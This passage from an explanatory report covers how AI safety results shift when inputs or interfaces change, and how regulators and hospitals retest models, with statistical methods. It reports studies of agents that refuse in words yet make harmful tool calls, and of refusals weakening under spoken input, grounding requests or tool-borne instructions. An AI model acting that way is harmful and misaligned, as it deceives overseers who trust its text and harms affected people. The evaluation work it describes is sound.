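| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | Child's voice | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | Slurred speech | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell that the speaker was a child and could identify the appropriate response, but it still gave a direct answer 59.5% of the time. It would have done well on separate tests of audio perception and written safety, so the problem showed up only in a test that combined the two.

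The scoring is strict, because an answer earns credit only if it mentions the cue. Most of the voices were also synthetic. When Wang and colleagues tested several other cues with recordings of real people instead of synthetic speech, the average safety and privacy scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. They did not repeat the tests of children's voices or slurred speech with real recordings, though human listeners identified both cues about 98% of the time.

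Other studies find that even plain refusals can weaken. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that audio models often accept harmful spoken requests that they refuse in writing, and that they are considerably less safe than their underlying language models. *RedVox* (2026) found that harmful answers in open models generally increased from text, to text accompanied by a sound, to speech. In one comparison, adding a recording of only silence or noise to an identical written request raised harmful answers by up to 20% for the model Voxtral. Silence adds nothing to the meaning of a request, so this comparison cleanly isolates the effect of the new input.

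Wang and colleagues tested different models with different requests, so these results do not contradict theirs. But these results do mean that a good result for speech on one model, including GPT-4o, is weak evidence about another model.

### Tests in newer system cards

By 2026, OpenAI had added tests designed for speech. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model with the one that powered the older Advanced Voice Mode. One set of tests starts from recordings that users agreed to share, and another uses synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. The best possible score is 1.

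| Topic | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, new model | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the model for companionship, the synthetic test shows a clear improvement while the real recordings show a decline. The decline is not statistically significant, but the recordings don't confirm the improvement. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic requests may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous.

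The comparison also favours the new model. OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that the old models had handled poorly, so a new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would still tend to score higher. The card also does not make clear whether the new model received the recordings themselves or transcripts. If it received transcripts, the test leaves out tone and background noise, as the converted tests did.

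Google DeepMind reports text and image safety separately for its Gemini models, and the two can change independently. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) lists changes from the previous version of −1.18% for text and −21.7% for images. A negative number appears to mean fewer violations, since the model card describes the overall result as an improvement. For a later model, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists −3.9% for text and 0% for images. A developer who had measured only text would have underestimated the first model's improvement on images and wrongly assumed that the second had also improved on them.

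Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a voice model but contains no safety results for speech. For the most severe risks, it relies on an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that stayed below Google's danger levels. Reusing evidence this way is sensible for risks that only a highly capable model could pose. It cannot show whether the voice model responds properly to a child, because a model does not need to be very capable to fail at that.

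When a model produces pictures, the developer also has to check those pictures. For *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI tested the model together with its safeguards, using requests designed to produce forbidden pictures.

### Pointing instead of answering

Changing the form of the output can weaken refusals even when the input stays the same. Some vision models can mark where something is in a picture, a task called grounding. Such a model might decline to say which person in a photograph looks like a thief but draw a box around someone when told to mark the thief.

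*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on harmful requests phrased both as questions and as requests to mark something in an image. The original model refused 45.7% of the questions but 4.9% of the marking requests. After further training on examples unlike these, it refused 68.9% of the marking requests. It needlessly refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to the training examples, and it kept its ability to locate objects. Further training can therefore reduce this weakness, but a test of written answers alone would not have revealed it.

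### From words to actions

With tools, this problem applies to acting as well as pointing. An agent with access to a bank account can make a fraudulent transfer and write only "Done", which a text classifier would label harmless.

Some models looked safe in earlier tests only because they lacked the means to do harm. A chatbot asked to send a threatening email may reply that it cannot send email. A careless test could count this as a refusal, but the model never objected to the threat and may send it once it has an email tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* therefore counts an answer as a refusal only if the model declines on safety grounds. When the model has tools, the paper checks whether it called the function that would carry out the request.

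A model can also refuse in words and act anyway. The table shows how an invented agent handles 100 harmful requests.

| | Makes the harmful call | Doesn't make it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in words | 20 | 40 |
| Doesn't refuse in words | 30 | 10 |

A text test would give this agent a refusal rate of 60%, but the agent carries out 50 of the 100 requests. In 20 cases it refuses and also makes the harmful call, which is a third of its 60 refusals and 40% of its 50 harmful calls.

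*Mind the GAP* (2026) gives a figure of the first kind. With system messages that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in words, or 79.3%. Ordinary system messages might produce a lower rate. Some of the calls may also have been exploratory, made before the model decided to refuse, but a call that releases private data does harm whatever the model writes next.

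*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A monitor that read only the text would have misclassified these turns as refusals.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models as chatbots and as agents, using 2,304 prompts across several subject areas. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. The gap was at most 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. This maximum does not describe a typical model, but it rules out substituting a chat score for a test with tools.

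Harmful requests can also reach the model through its tools. Wang and colleagues found that refusals dropped sharply when an unsafe instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user. A test in which every harmful request comes from the user cannot measure this drop.

Developers have started to test a model's chat and agent roles separately. Anthropic, for example, reports Claude Mythos 5.1's results on chat requests apart from its results on malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. In the chat tests, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic includes on its own website. A company that uses the model without those instructions cannot rely on the better result.

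It is unclear how much improving a model's text refusals can repair its behaviour with tools. In four of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, an internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model chose an action. Restoring the signal stopped only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so something else must cause the rest. *Before Retrieval Begins* instead trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with answers, with no tool calls. In three combinations of model and training method, harmful calls decreased and harmless ones continued. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it called the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so results from another run could differ.

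## What regulators require when inputs change

Most of the companies and hospitals described so far decided for themselves what to retest after a change. For medical devices, the law can require a company to get a regulator's approval before making a change. It is less clear who has to act when a hospital replaces a scanner but the company whose AI reads the images has changed nothing.

In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to an authorised device usually has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new marketing submission. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the agency's text, explains that Congress created an alternative in December 2022. A company can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its submission for the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the company may later make the changes it describes without a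 new submission. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials stressed that these plans are optional.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA issued its current guidance on predetermined change control plans on 18 August 2025, after an earlier edition of 4 December 2024, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). FDA's summary of the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists the same three parts as the earlier one. The current edition also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

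FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) describes each part in detail. The table applies those parts to one of the guidance's hypothetical products, software that helps diagnose skin lesions. The benefit and risk in the last row are only illustrations.

| Part | What it contains | Skin-lesion software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and how the changed product should perform | Run on phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification |
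| Modification protocol | The data, tests and pass marks for each change, and the steps for releasing it | A method for testing each new phone, and the lowest acceptable result |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | More clinics could use the software, but a phone's colour processing might disguise a lesion |

A new source of the same signal, such as a different make, model or version of a scanner, may qualify for a plan. A limited new type of input, such as the patient's age, or a transformation of existing inputs, such as rescaling their values, may also qualify. FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the company can test. The changes must also keep the product within its intended use.

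### Phones, a thermal camera and patients

In the FDA's example, a company has validated skin-lesion software with one camera, for use by primary care staff. Its authorised plan covers phones and tablets with an ordinary two-dimensional camera. The company later considers three changes.

| Change | In the plan? | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Two more phones that meet the specification and perform statistically as well as the original camera | Yes | No |
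| A thermographic camera, which records heat | No | Yes |
| A version that patients use themselves | No | Yes |

The phones record the same kind of signal as the original camera, but the thermographic camera records a different one. Tests on ordinary photographs therefore provide almost no evidence of how a model will perform on thermal images. The version for patients might receive the same photographs as before, but FDA requires a new submission because use by patients creates risks that the plan did not cover, such as photographing the wrong mole or misunderstanding the result.

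A new phone has to meet the specification and pass the test. A specification alone would be a weak safeguard, because two cameras with the same resolution can process colour and brightness differently, which may shift a model's scores. A phone's manufacturer can also change that processing in a software update. The phone would still meet the specification, much as the mammography machines in Aberdeen were the same machines after their upgrade. FDA's list of possible changes includes new versions of an imaging system, so a plan could require a retest after such an update, though the skin-lesion example doesn't mention such a retest.

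The company also has to carry out the plan as written. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrained its model as planned but had to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answers). It needed a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. Similarly, if a company promised to check a new scanner against biopsies and the biopsies were slow to arrive, it could not use doctors' opinions instead without a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but breaking an authorised plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or go to court.

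Several of the questions that FDA suggests for the protocol apply directly to interface changes:

- Did the test data come from the systems and settings that the product will actually use?
- Which ways of capturing the data need separate results?
- How will the company make sure that a gain in sensitivity doesn't cost too much specificity?
- If patients' old data are available, will the company run them through the updated model?
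- When will the company return devices to the previous version?

Returning to the previous version of the model helps if the company's own update caused the problem, but not if a hospital's scanner has changed, because the old model would still receive the new images.

FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under a plan were adequate, which could let a product move far from the version the agency examined. A rule limits this in the 510(k) route, which many companies use to get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the company must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use the changed version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

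### PathAI's new slide scanners

In 2025, PathAI added two Roche slide scanners, the VENTANA DP 200 and DP 600, to its product AISight Dx under a plan that FDA had already authorised. CLP Magazine reports that FDA authorised the plan less than a month earlier, as part of the product's clearance.

The AISight Dx example is much weaker evidence that a plan can keep an AI model safe with a new scanner. AISight Dx is an image management system, which stores and displays slides for pathologists, who make the diagnosis. PathAI's chief executive, Andy Beck, described AI-powered diagnostics as something to come "over time". FDA had also cleared both scanners in 2024 as part of Roche's own products. The main question was therefore whether a pathologist could still read the slides properly on the screen.

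People often cope with changes that disrupt a model, as the human readers in Aberdeen did. If PathAI added a diagnostic model to AISight Dx, the software's results for displaying slides from the Roche scanners would not show that the model could interpret those slides.

### When the hospital changes the scanner

A PCCP covers changes that a company makes to its own product. A hospital that upgrades a scanner is not carrying out the AI company's plan, and the company may not know about the upgrade.

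British rules and guidance divide the work between manufacturers and hospitals. The Royal College of Radiologists explains that manufacturers remain legally responsible for post-market surveillance (watching how a product performs after its sale). Hospital departments are responsible for local monitoring and clinical governance (how a hospital oversees the quality of its care). The table compares these responsibilities for a scanner upgrade.

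| | AI maker | Hospital department |
|---|---|---|
| What it is likely to know | How the model works, and what other hospitals have reported | The date of the upgrade, and what human readers decided about the same patients |
| Before the upgrade | Tell customers which scanner versions it has validated | Ask whether the maker has validated the new version |
| After the upgrade | Analyse performance data and reports from users | Compare the model's results across scanners and software versions, and track disagreements with human readers |
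| If results change | Find the cause, then recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model | Tell the maker, report any incident to the regulator, and suspend use if necessary |

Much of the right-hand column is professional advice rather than law. However, since October 2024, British providers have had a legal duty to keep an inventory of any software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. They must record the software company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which they first installed the product and the current version. They don't have to record the scanner's own software version. The Aberdeen upgrade would therefore have left Mia's entry unchanged, although the scanner's version number in the image headers revealed the cause.

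The College suggests, for example, that if the rate of disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the affected cases and monitor more closely until it found the cause. Waiting for two audits may be too slow after an upgrade, which can change every image from one day to the next. A department that knows the upgrade date can compare the share of patients flagged in the weeks before and after. The College accepts that staff who are only looking for a change need not establish the right answer for every case, provided they use the same method each time.

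### When a shift is significant

An expert group convened by Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, considered which shifts in a model's data or performance require action. The group recommends judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and impact (review by Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*).

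By these criteria, the Aberdeen upgrade was clearly significant, because it caused an abrupt, large rise in recalls that would have sent many healthy women for unnecessary tests if the service had relied on the model. Such a shift calls for a fast response, though a new threshold can be enough to fix it. If patients' ages change slowly and performance stays within preset limits, only monitoring might be required.

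Rotalinti and colleagues give no numerical limits, because a change that is tolerable in a screening programme might be dangerous in an emergency department. They also point out that the size of a change can be measured in different ways, such as the fall in AUC, the rise in calibration error or the share of patients whose care would change. For a new scanner, the share of patients is often the most useful measure, since a large rise in recalls may not show up in AUC. The maker and the hospital would need to agree on a limit before the upgrade, or patients could receive the wrong advice while the two argue about what counts as significant.

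The review also suggests investigating a shift by first checking whether performance has got worse, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and finally examining how staff label the cases. In breast screening, the first step could take years, because some missed cancers appear only later. After an abrupt shift, it would be quicker to start with the scanner's software version, which takes minutes to check.

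Rotalinti and colleagues report that emerging guidance gives the maker the main responsibility for monitoring and managing these shifts. Regulators generally use audits and other rules to make sure the maker does this, rather than monitoring each product themselves. This leaves a gap if the hospital doesn't tell the maker about an upgrade. The AI software could close much of this gap by reading the version number in each image's header and warning staff about any version the maker hasn't tested. In Aberdeen, such a warning could have appeared with the first image after the upgrade.

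A hospital that finds a problem with a model may not be allowed to fix it itself. The review treats a new decision threshold as a change to the model's definition of a positive case, which the manufacturer makes on clinical advice and which could greatly affect safety. The hospital can stop using the model immediately, but it would normally need the manufacturer to recalibrate it.

### Substantial modification in the EU

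The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show through a conformity assessment that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

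The Act therefore gives planned changes much the same advantage as FDA does. If the maker of skin-lesion software had included phones that meet a given specification in its first assessment, adding one would not be a substantial modification. The maker would have a good case for this reading because the definition of substantial modification excludes every planned change. There is some room for dispute, because a separate provision expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after their sale, and a fixed model that receives pictures from a new phone does not continue to learn.

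The definition is harder to apply to a hospital's new scanner. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, and a new scanner can reduce it. But the definition concerns a change to the AI system, and the maker could argue that a separate scanner isn't part of the system it sold. The duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system, fit this case better. A deployer must follow the maker's instructions and monitor the system. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital chooses its scanners, so it would struggle to argue that their images are solely the AI maker's concern.

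A hospital can also take on the maker's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system itself. Whether changing a threshold counts as a substantial modification would depend on what the maker had planned and what its instructions allow. This is another reason for a maker to describe in advance how a site may recalibrate the model after an upgrade.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

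- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

The rules were delayed partly because companies first needed technical standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Upgrading a hospital's scanner doesn't change the AI product's design, so an older model could stay outside the new rules for years while its inputs change repeatedly. Existing medical device law would still apply to the model.

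Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final compromise keeps most medical AI high-risk under the EU AI Act, except for a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves. Medical companies had wanted to follow device law alone. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that the provisional deal did include a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and apply the Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke.

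### Safety reports for general-purpose models

The AI Act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the postponement did not affect them. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it prepare a report for each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable.

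A company must update the report if it has reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in what the model can do because of further training, access to additional tools or more computing power when it answers. Another is a material change in how the model is used or built into other systems. If the company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

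The explicit mention of tools matters because a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still make harmful tool calls. However, the company decides which changes are material, and the code sets no numerical threshold. Adding a payment tool would probably count as material, but rewording a tool description might not, even though rewording lowered agents' scores in MCPEvol-Bench nearly as much as adding a tool did.

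The code also binds the companies that make the models but not the many businesses that connect them to tools. If a shop gives an assistant access to its refund system, the model's maker may not know, just as Kheiron might not know that a hospital had upgraded its scanner. The general trigger for changes in use could cover a widespread new practice, but one shop's mistake is unlikely to set it off.

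### Approving a test before the input exists

In a summary republished by Mondaq as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk argue that a change control plan can bring improvements to market sooner, provided the company specifies and validates the changes in advance and then follows the plan exactly.

Correcting a threshold quickly can also benefit patients. In the invented clinic, the new interface led staff to recall 180 more healthy people for every 1,000 screened. If the clinic screened 1,000 people a month and had to wait three months for approval of a new threshold, 540 more healthy people would have unnecessary tests. The clinic could switch the model off, but it would lose the model's help in finding people who have the condition. An authorised plan could let the maker correct the threshold as soon as it had enough data.

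The main objection is that FDA approves the test before anyone has seen the new input. If the clinic's plan had required only an AUC of at least 0.90, the new interface would have passed with 0.93, and the maker could have released it despite the extra recalls. A better plan would also set limits for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, but it could still miss a new kind of fault. For example, a future phone might automatically smooth skin in a way that hides only one rare type of melanoma. The software could then pass a test on a few hundred ordinary lesions and still miss that melanoma.

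A new submission gives reviewers a chance to ask about the smoothing, though they may not think of it either. But it also lets the company choose its tests after seeing how the product performs. A pass mark fixed in advance, like Waymo's targets, prevents this.

The objection is therefore stronger for some changes than for others. A test written years ago can verify a reversible re-encoding, because the converted data should match the original exactly. It can also work for a new scanner that measures the same thing as the old one, if the company tests enough cases and reports results for important groups separately. It is least reliable when the input contains a new kind of information, and FDA's decision to exclude the thermographic camera is consistent with this. Even with a patient's age, one of the limited additions that FDA may accept, a model could learn to dismiss suspicious lesions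 in young people, so a plan for adding age should require separate results by age group.

FDA also asks companies how they will test difficult cases and monitor the product after an update, which could reveal some faults that a fixed test misses. Little experience exists to show how well this works. According to CLP Magazine, the 510(k) database contained fewer than 60 devices with an authorised plan by July 2025.

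## How to design a retest

A change control plan has to name its tests and pass marks before anyone sees the new input. Some tests take minutes and others take years, so it makes sense to run the quickest ones first and stop once a result is decisive.

| Step | What it needs | Result that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Check formats and units | Some saved inputs | The model receives exactly the same numbers as before |
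| Compare outputs without labels | The same cases through both interfaces | So few answers change that even the worst case would be acceptable |
| Run a labelled paired test | The same cases, with known right answers | The loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, on every measure and for every group that matters |
| Repeat the full validation | New cases, labels and safety tests | The system meets its original requirements |

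If the format check reveals an offset that nobody subtracted, the developer should correct it before paying for labels. If the new interface adds information or abilities, the developer should go straight to the full validation, because the old cases don't cover them.

A format check can be enough when a satellite offset or chat template changes. A new scanner also needs other tests, but a format check may still find a wrong unit or an untested software version within minutes.

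### The disagreement bound

Even without labels, the share of answers that differ between the interfaces limits how far the error rate can move. To derive this limit for n cases, call a case "lost" if the model gets it right only with the old interface, and "gained" if it gets it right only with the new one. The other cases have the same effect on both error rates, so:

change in error rate = (lost − gained) / n

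A case can be lost or gained only if its answer changes, so performance can't rise or fall by more than the share of answers that changed. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives the same bound for two diagnostic tests on the same patients.

The bound is weak when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose 200 answers change among 10,000 mammograms, or 2%. At Aberdeen's prevalence of 0.8%, 80 of the women have cancer. If the model used to find 72 of them, all 72 could be among the changed answers, and it would now find none, even though its overall error rate has moved by at most two points. To guarantee that sensitivity falls by no more than five points, or 4 of the 80 cancers, at most 4 answers in 10,000 could change.

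Counting new flags and lost flags separately helps, because the model can start missing a cancer it used to catch only when a flag disappears. If 190 of the 200 changes were new flags, the model lost at most ten cancers, and radiologists could review those ten cases in an afternoon. Only the changed cases need labels, since the others don't affect the difference in error counts between the old and new setups. The radiologists might still miss a cancer that becomes visible only later.

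*Suitability Filter* (2025) describes another way to retest without labels. The method estimates the probability that each answer is right, then tests whether the average probability has fallen by more than a set amount. This works only if the estimates stay well calibrated on the new scanner's images.

### Non-inferiority

Finding no significant loss does not show that the loss is small. Suppose a hospital runs ten cancer cases through both interfaces, and the model misses two with the new interface that it detected with the old one, with no new detections to offset them. Sensitivity in this sample has fallen by 20 percentage points, but McNemar's test, which *BRIDGE* (2026) lists as the standard way to compare two trained models on the same observations, would find no significant difference.

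A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new interface is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Before the test, the developer sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance. The new interface passes only if every value in the 95% confidence interval for the change in performance is better than a loss of that size. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, this is the same as a one-sided test with a 2.5% error rate. An interface that loses exactly the margin would therefore pass about 2.5% of the time.

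With a margin of five points, a service like Aberdeen's, which found 450 cancers in three years, would accept missing up to 22 more of them. Doctors have to decide whether that is tolerable. Losses can also accumulate across upgrades. Three upgrades that each lowered sensitivity by five points would take it from 90% to 75%, even if every one passed. Comparing each upgrade with the version that went through the full validation, instead of with the previous upgrade, prevents this.

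### How many cases

Suppose sensitivity is 90% with both interfaces, the margin is five points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing (80% power). If different women go through each interface, each group needs this many cancers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 565

The number 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. In a paired test, differences between women drop out, and only the discordant cancers matter, meaning those that the model flags with one interface but not the other. If 4% are discordant:

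n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.04 / 0.05² ≈ 126

The last column of the table uses Aberdeen's rate of about 18,600 screens a year.

| Design | Cancers | Screens at 0.8% prevalence | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 565 in each | 70,600 in each | 3.8 years for each |
| Paired, 18% discordant | 565 | 70,600 | 3.8 years |
| Paired, 10% discordant | 314 | 39,250 | 2.1 years |
| Paired, 4% discordant | 126 | 15,750 | 10 months |
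| Paired, none discordant | 73 | 9,125 | 6 months |

If the two interfaces' misses were independent, 18% of cancers would be discordant, and pairing would only remove the need for a second group. The last row, calculated with a formula from Tango, shows that even perfect agreement on 50 cancers is too little evidence for a five-point margin.

The figure of 126 cancers is somewhat low. Suppose the model loses three of the 126 and gains two. The usual formula gives a largest plausible loss of 4.3 points, so the new interface passes. Tango's method, which is more accurate with such small counts, gives 5.4 points, so it fails. In Tango's simulations of 30 patients, two simpler tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly passed an inferior treatment up to 18.7% of the time. Reaching 80% power with Tango's method requires roughly 190 cancers, or about 23,750 screens.

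A retest has to measure specificity as well as sensitivity. The Aberdeen upgrade would probably have passed on sensitivity alone, since it made Mia flag more women. Healthy women are plentiful, so the retest can use a strict margin for specificity. If Mia's answer changes for 10% of them, a margin of one percentage point requires about 7,850 healthy women, and the 15,750 screens contain nearly twice that number. A separate claim about women with dense breasts requires 126 cancers among those women.

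### Pairs without a second X-ray

An archive of known cancers could supply 126 cases at once, but only if someone can produce the images that the new interface would have made. Taking a second X-ray to get them would expose each woman to radiation for no medical benefit.

If only the software has changed, the original exposure is enough for a retest. A hospital can keep the raw detector data and process it with both software versions. In Aberdeen, this would have shown which women's results the upgrade changed. A hospital that stores only finished images has to start saving the raw data before the upgrade.

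If the hardware has changed, a developer can simulate the new images. Soliman did this for CT scans without raw data, but warns that added noise doesn't fully reproduce a real reduction in dose, which also changes the texture of the noise. A simulation can therefore reveal a problem more convincingly than it can rule one out. Paired tests also measure only changes in performance, so they can miss failures that occur under every condition. One of Soliman's scans contained ten nodules, and the model found none of them under any of the five conditions, so a paired test would record no loss for that scan.

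Microscope slides are much easier, since a laboratory can put the same piece of glass through two scanners without harming anyone.

For agents, developers can build pairs from recorded runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. In a later test, the software returns some of these outputs from the record and runs the other steps live. In one example, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent misreads the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's faulty order and runs the trading tool live to see whether a new version of the tool blocks the sale.

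Replaying every step would be useless here, because the tool's own code would never run. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to six repaired tools. Their tests detected 51 of these, and full replay detected none. No test using the same recordings could have detected 110 of the other 141, because those alterations either affected code that the recorded input never reached or left the decision on that input unchanged. All six incidents were short, and the model calls were simulated. The method can also go wrong if a tool reads something outside the record, such as a clock or a database.

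### Reweighting old results

Sometimes a developer can reuse old results without running anything. If the new inputs are a different mix of cases that the old test already covered, each old result can count for more or less, to match the new mix:

estimated new error = [w(x₁) × L₁ + … + w(xₙ) × Lₙ] / n

L is the loss on each old case, and w(x) is how common that kind of input is now, divided by how common it was in the old test. Suppose a service starts to see more women with dense breasts:

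| | Share of old test | Share now | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breasts | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 10% |
| Other women | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2% |

The old error rate was 3.6%, and the reweighted estimate is 6%. That estimate is only as reliable as the old test data. If the old test had included just ten women with dense breasts, half of the estimate would depend on those ten.

If the old test had included none, the weight would be 50% divided by zero, and there would be no results to multiply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. It states the general condition that anything that can occur in use must have had some chance of being sampled. Images from a new scanner usually fail this condition, as do radar images for a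 model tested only on photographs.

Reweighting can correct for a change in the pears but not for a change in the camera, so it can mislead even when the inputs look familiar. At the packing plant, bright pictures used to show mostly ripe pears, but with the new camera many show unripe ones. The old test included bright pictures, so the formula still produces a number, but it uses their old error rate and misses the new mistakes.

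### Alarms after the switch

A retest covers a limited number of cases, so staff also need to watch the system in use. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a useful intermediate stage called shadow mode, in which the model runs on real patients' data but clinicians don't see its results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for monitoring with stated error rates, and cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

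One established method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance:

today's sum = max(0, yesterday's sum + today's value − normal average − slack)

The slack absorbs ordinary variation, and an alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit. A second sum tracks falls in the same way. Suppose a model normally flags 13% of women, the slack is 0.5 percentage points, and the limit is 4 points. After an upgrade, the model flags 15% every day, so each day adds 1.5 points to the sum (the 2-point rise minus the slack). The sum reaches 4.5 on the third day and sets off the alarm.

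*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms by simulating a performance score that falls from 0.86 to 0.83, with a normal day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives the slack and limit in standard deviations.

| Slack | Limit | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
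|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 1 | 4 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 1 | 5 | 424 days | 62,519 days |

The fall of 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, which is less than the slack of 1, so the sum grows only on unusually bad days.

Larger changes are much easier to catch. The same team applied a noise-removing filter to mammograms partway through a simulated 120 days, with 100 exams a day. Specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. With one choice of settings, the monitoring chart detected the change after 3.1 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 285 days. The team tracked specificity because their data contained too few cancers to track sensitivity. Such a filter might also remove signs of small cancers, and the chart would then have shown only the improvement in specificity.

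CUSUM also needs a stable initial period to establish the normal average. If staff restart that period on the day of an upgrade, the faulty rate will become the new baseline. They should keep the old baseline until the new interface has passed its retest.

Another kind of alarm compares the whole distribution of outputs instead of an average. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed such measures for radiology, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, measured in bits, 1 for distributions with no overlap. A jump in the share of flagged patients from 10% to 30% gives only 0.047, while a rise from 10% to 11% gives 0.0002. Because even a disastrous change looks small on this scale, staff have to set the alarm limit from normal weekly variation.

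Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, illustrate the whole response with weekly scores from one scanner:

- **Week 6:** the scanner receives a software update.
- **Week 7:** the divergence exceeds its limit, and staff start to look for the cause.
- **Week 8:** staff carry out a limited rollback and pause the model, which sorts scans by urgency, while they fix errors in the preparation of the images.
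- **Week 10:** after a retest and the model's return to use, the divergence is back to normal.

The alarm detected the change without using any diagnoses, but only after the changed images had reached the model. The hospital controls the date of an update, so it could have tested the new images in shadow mode first.

### Outcomes that arrive late

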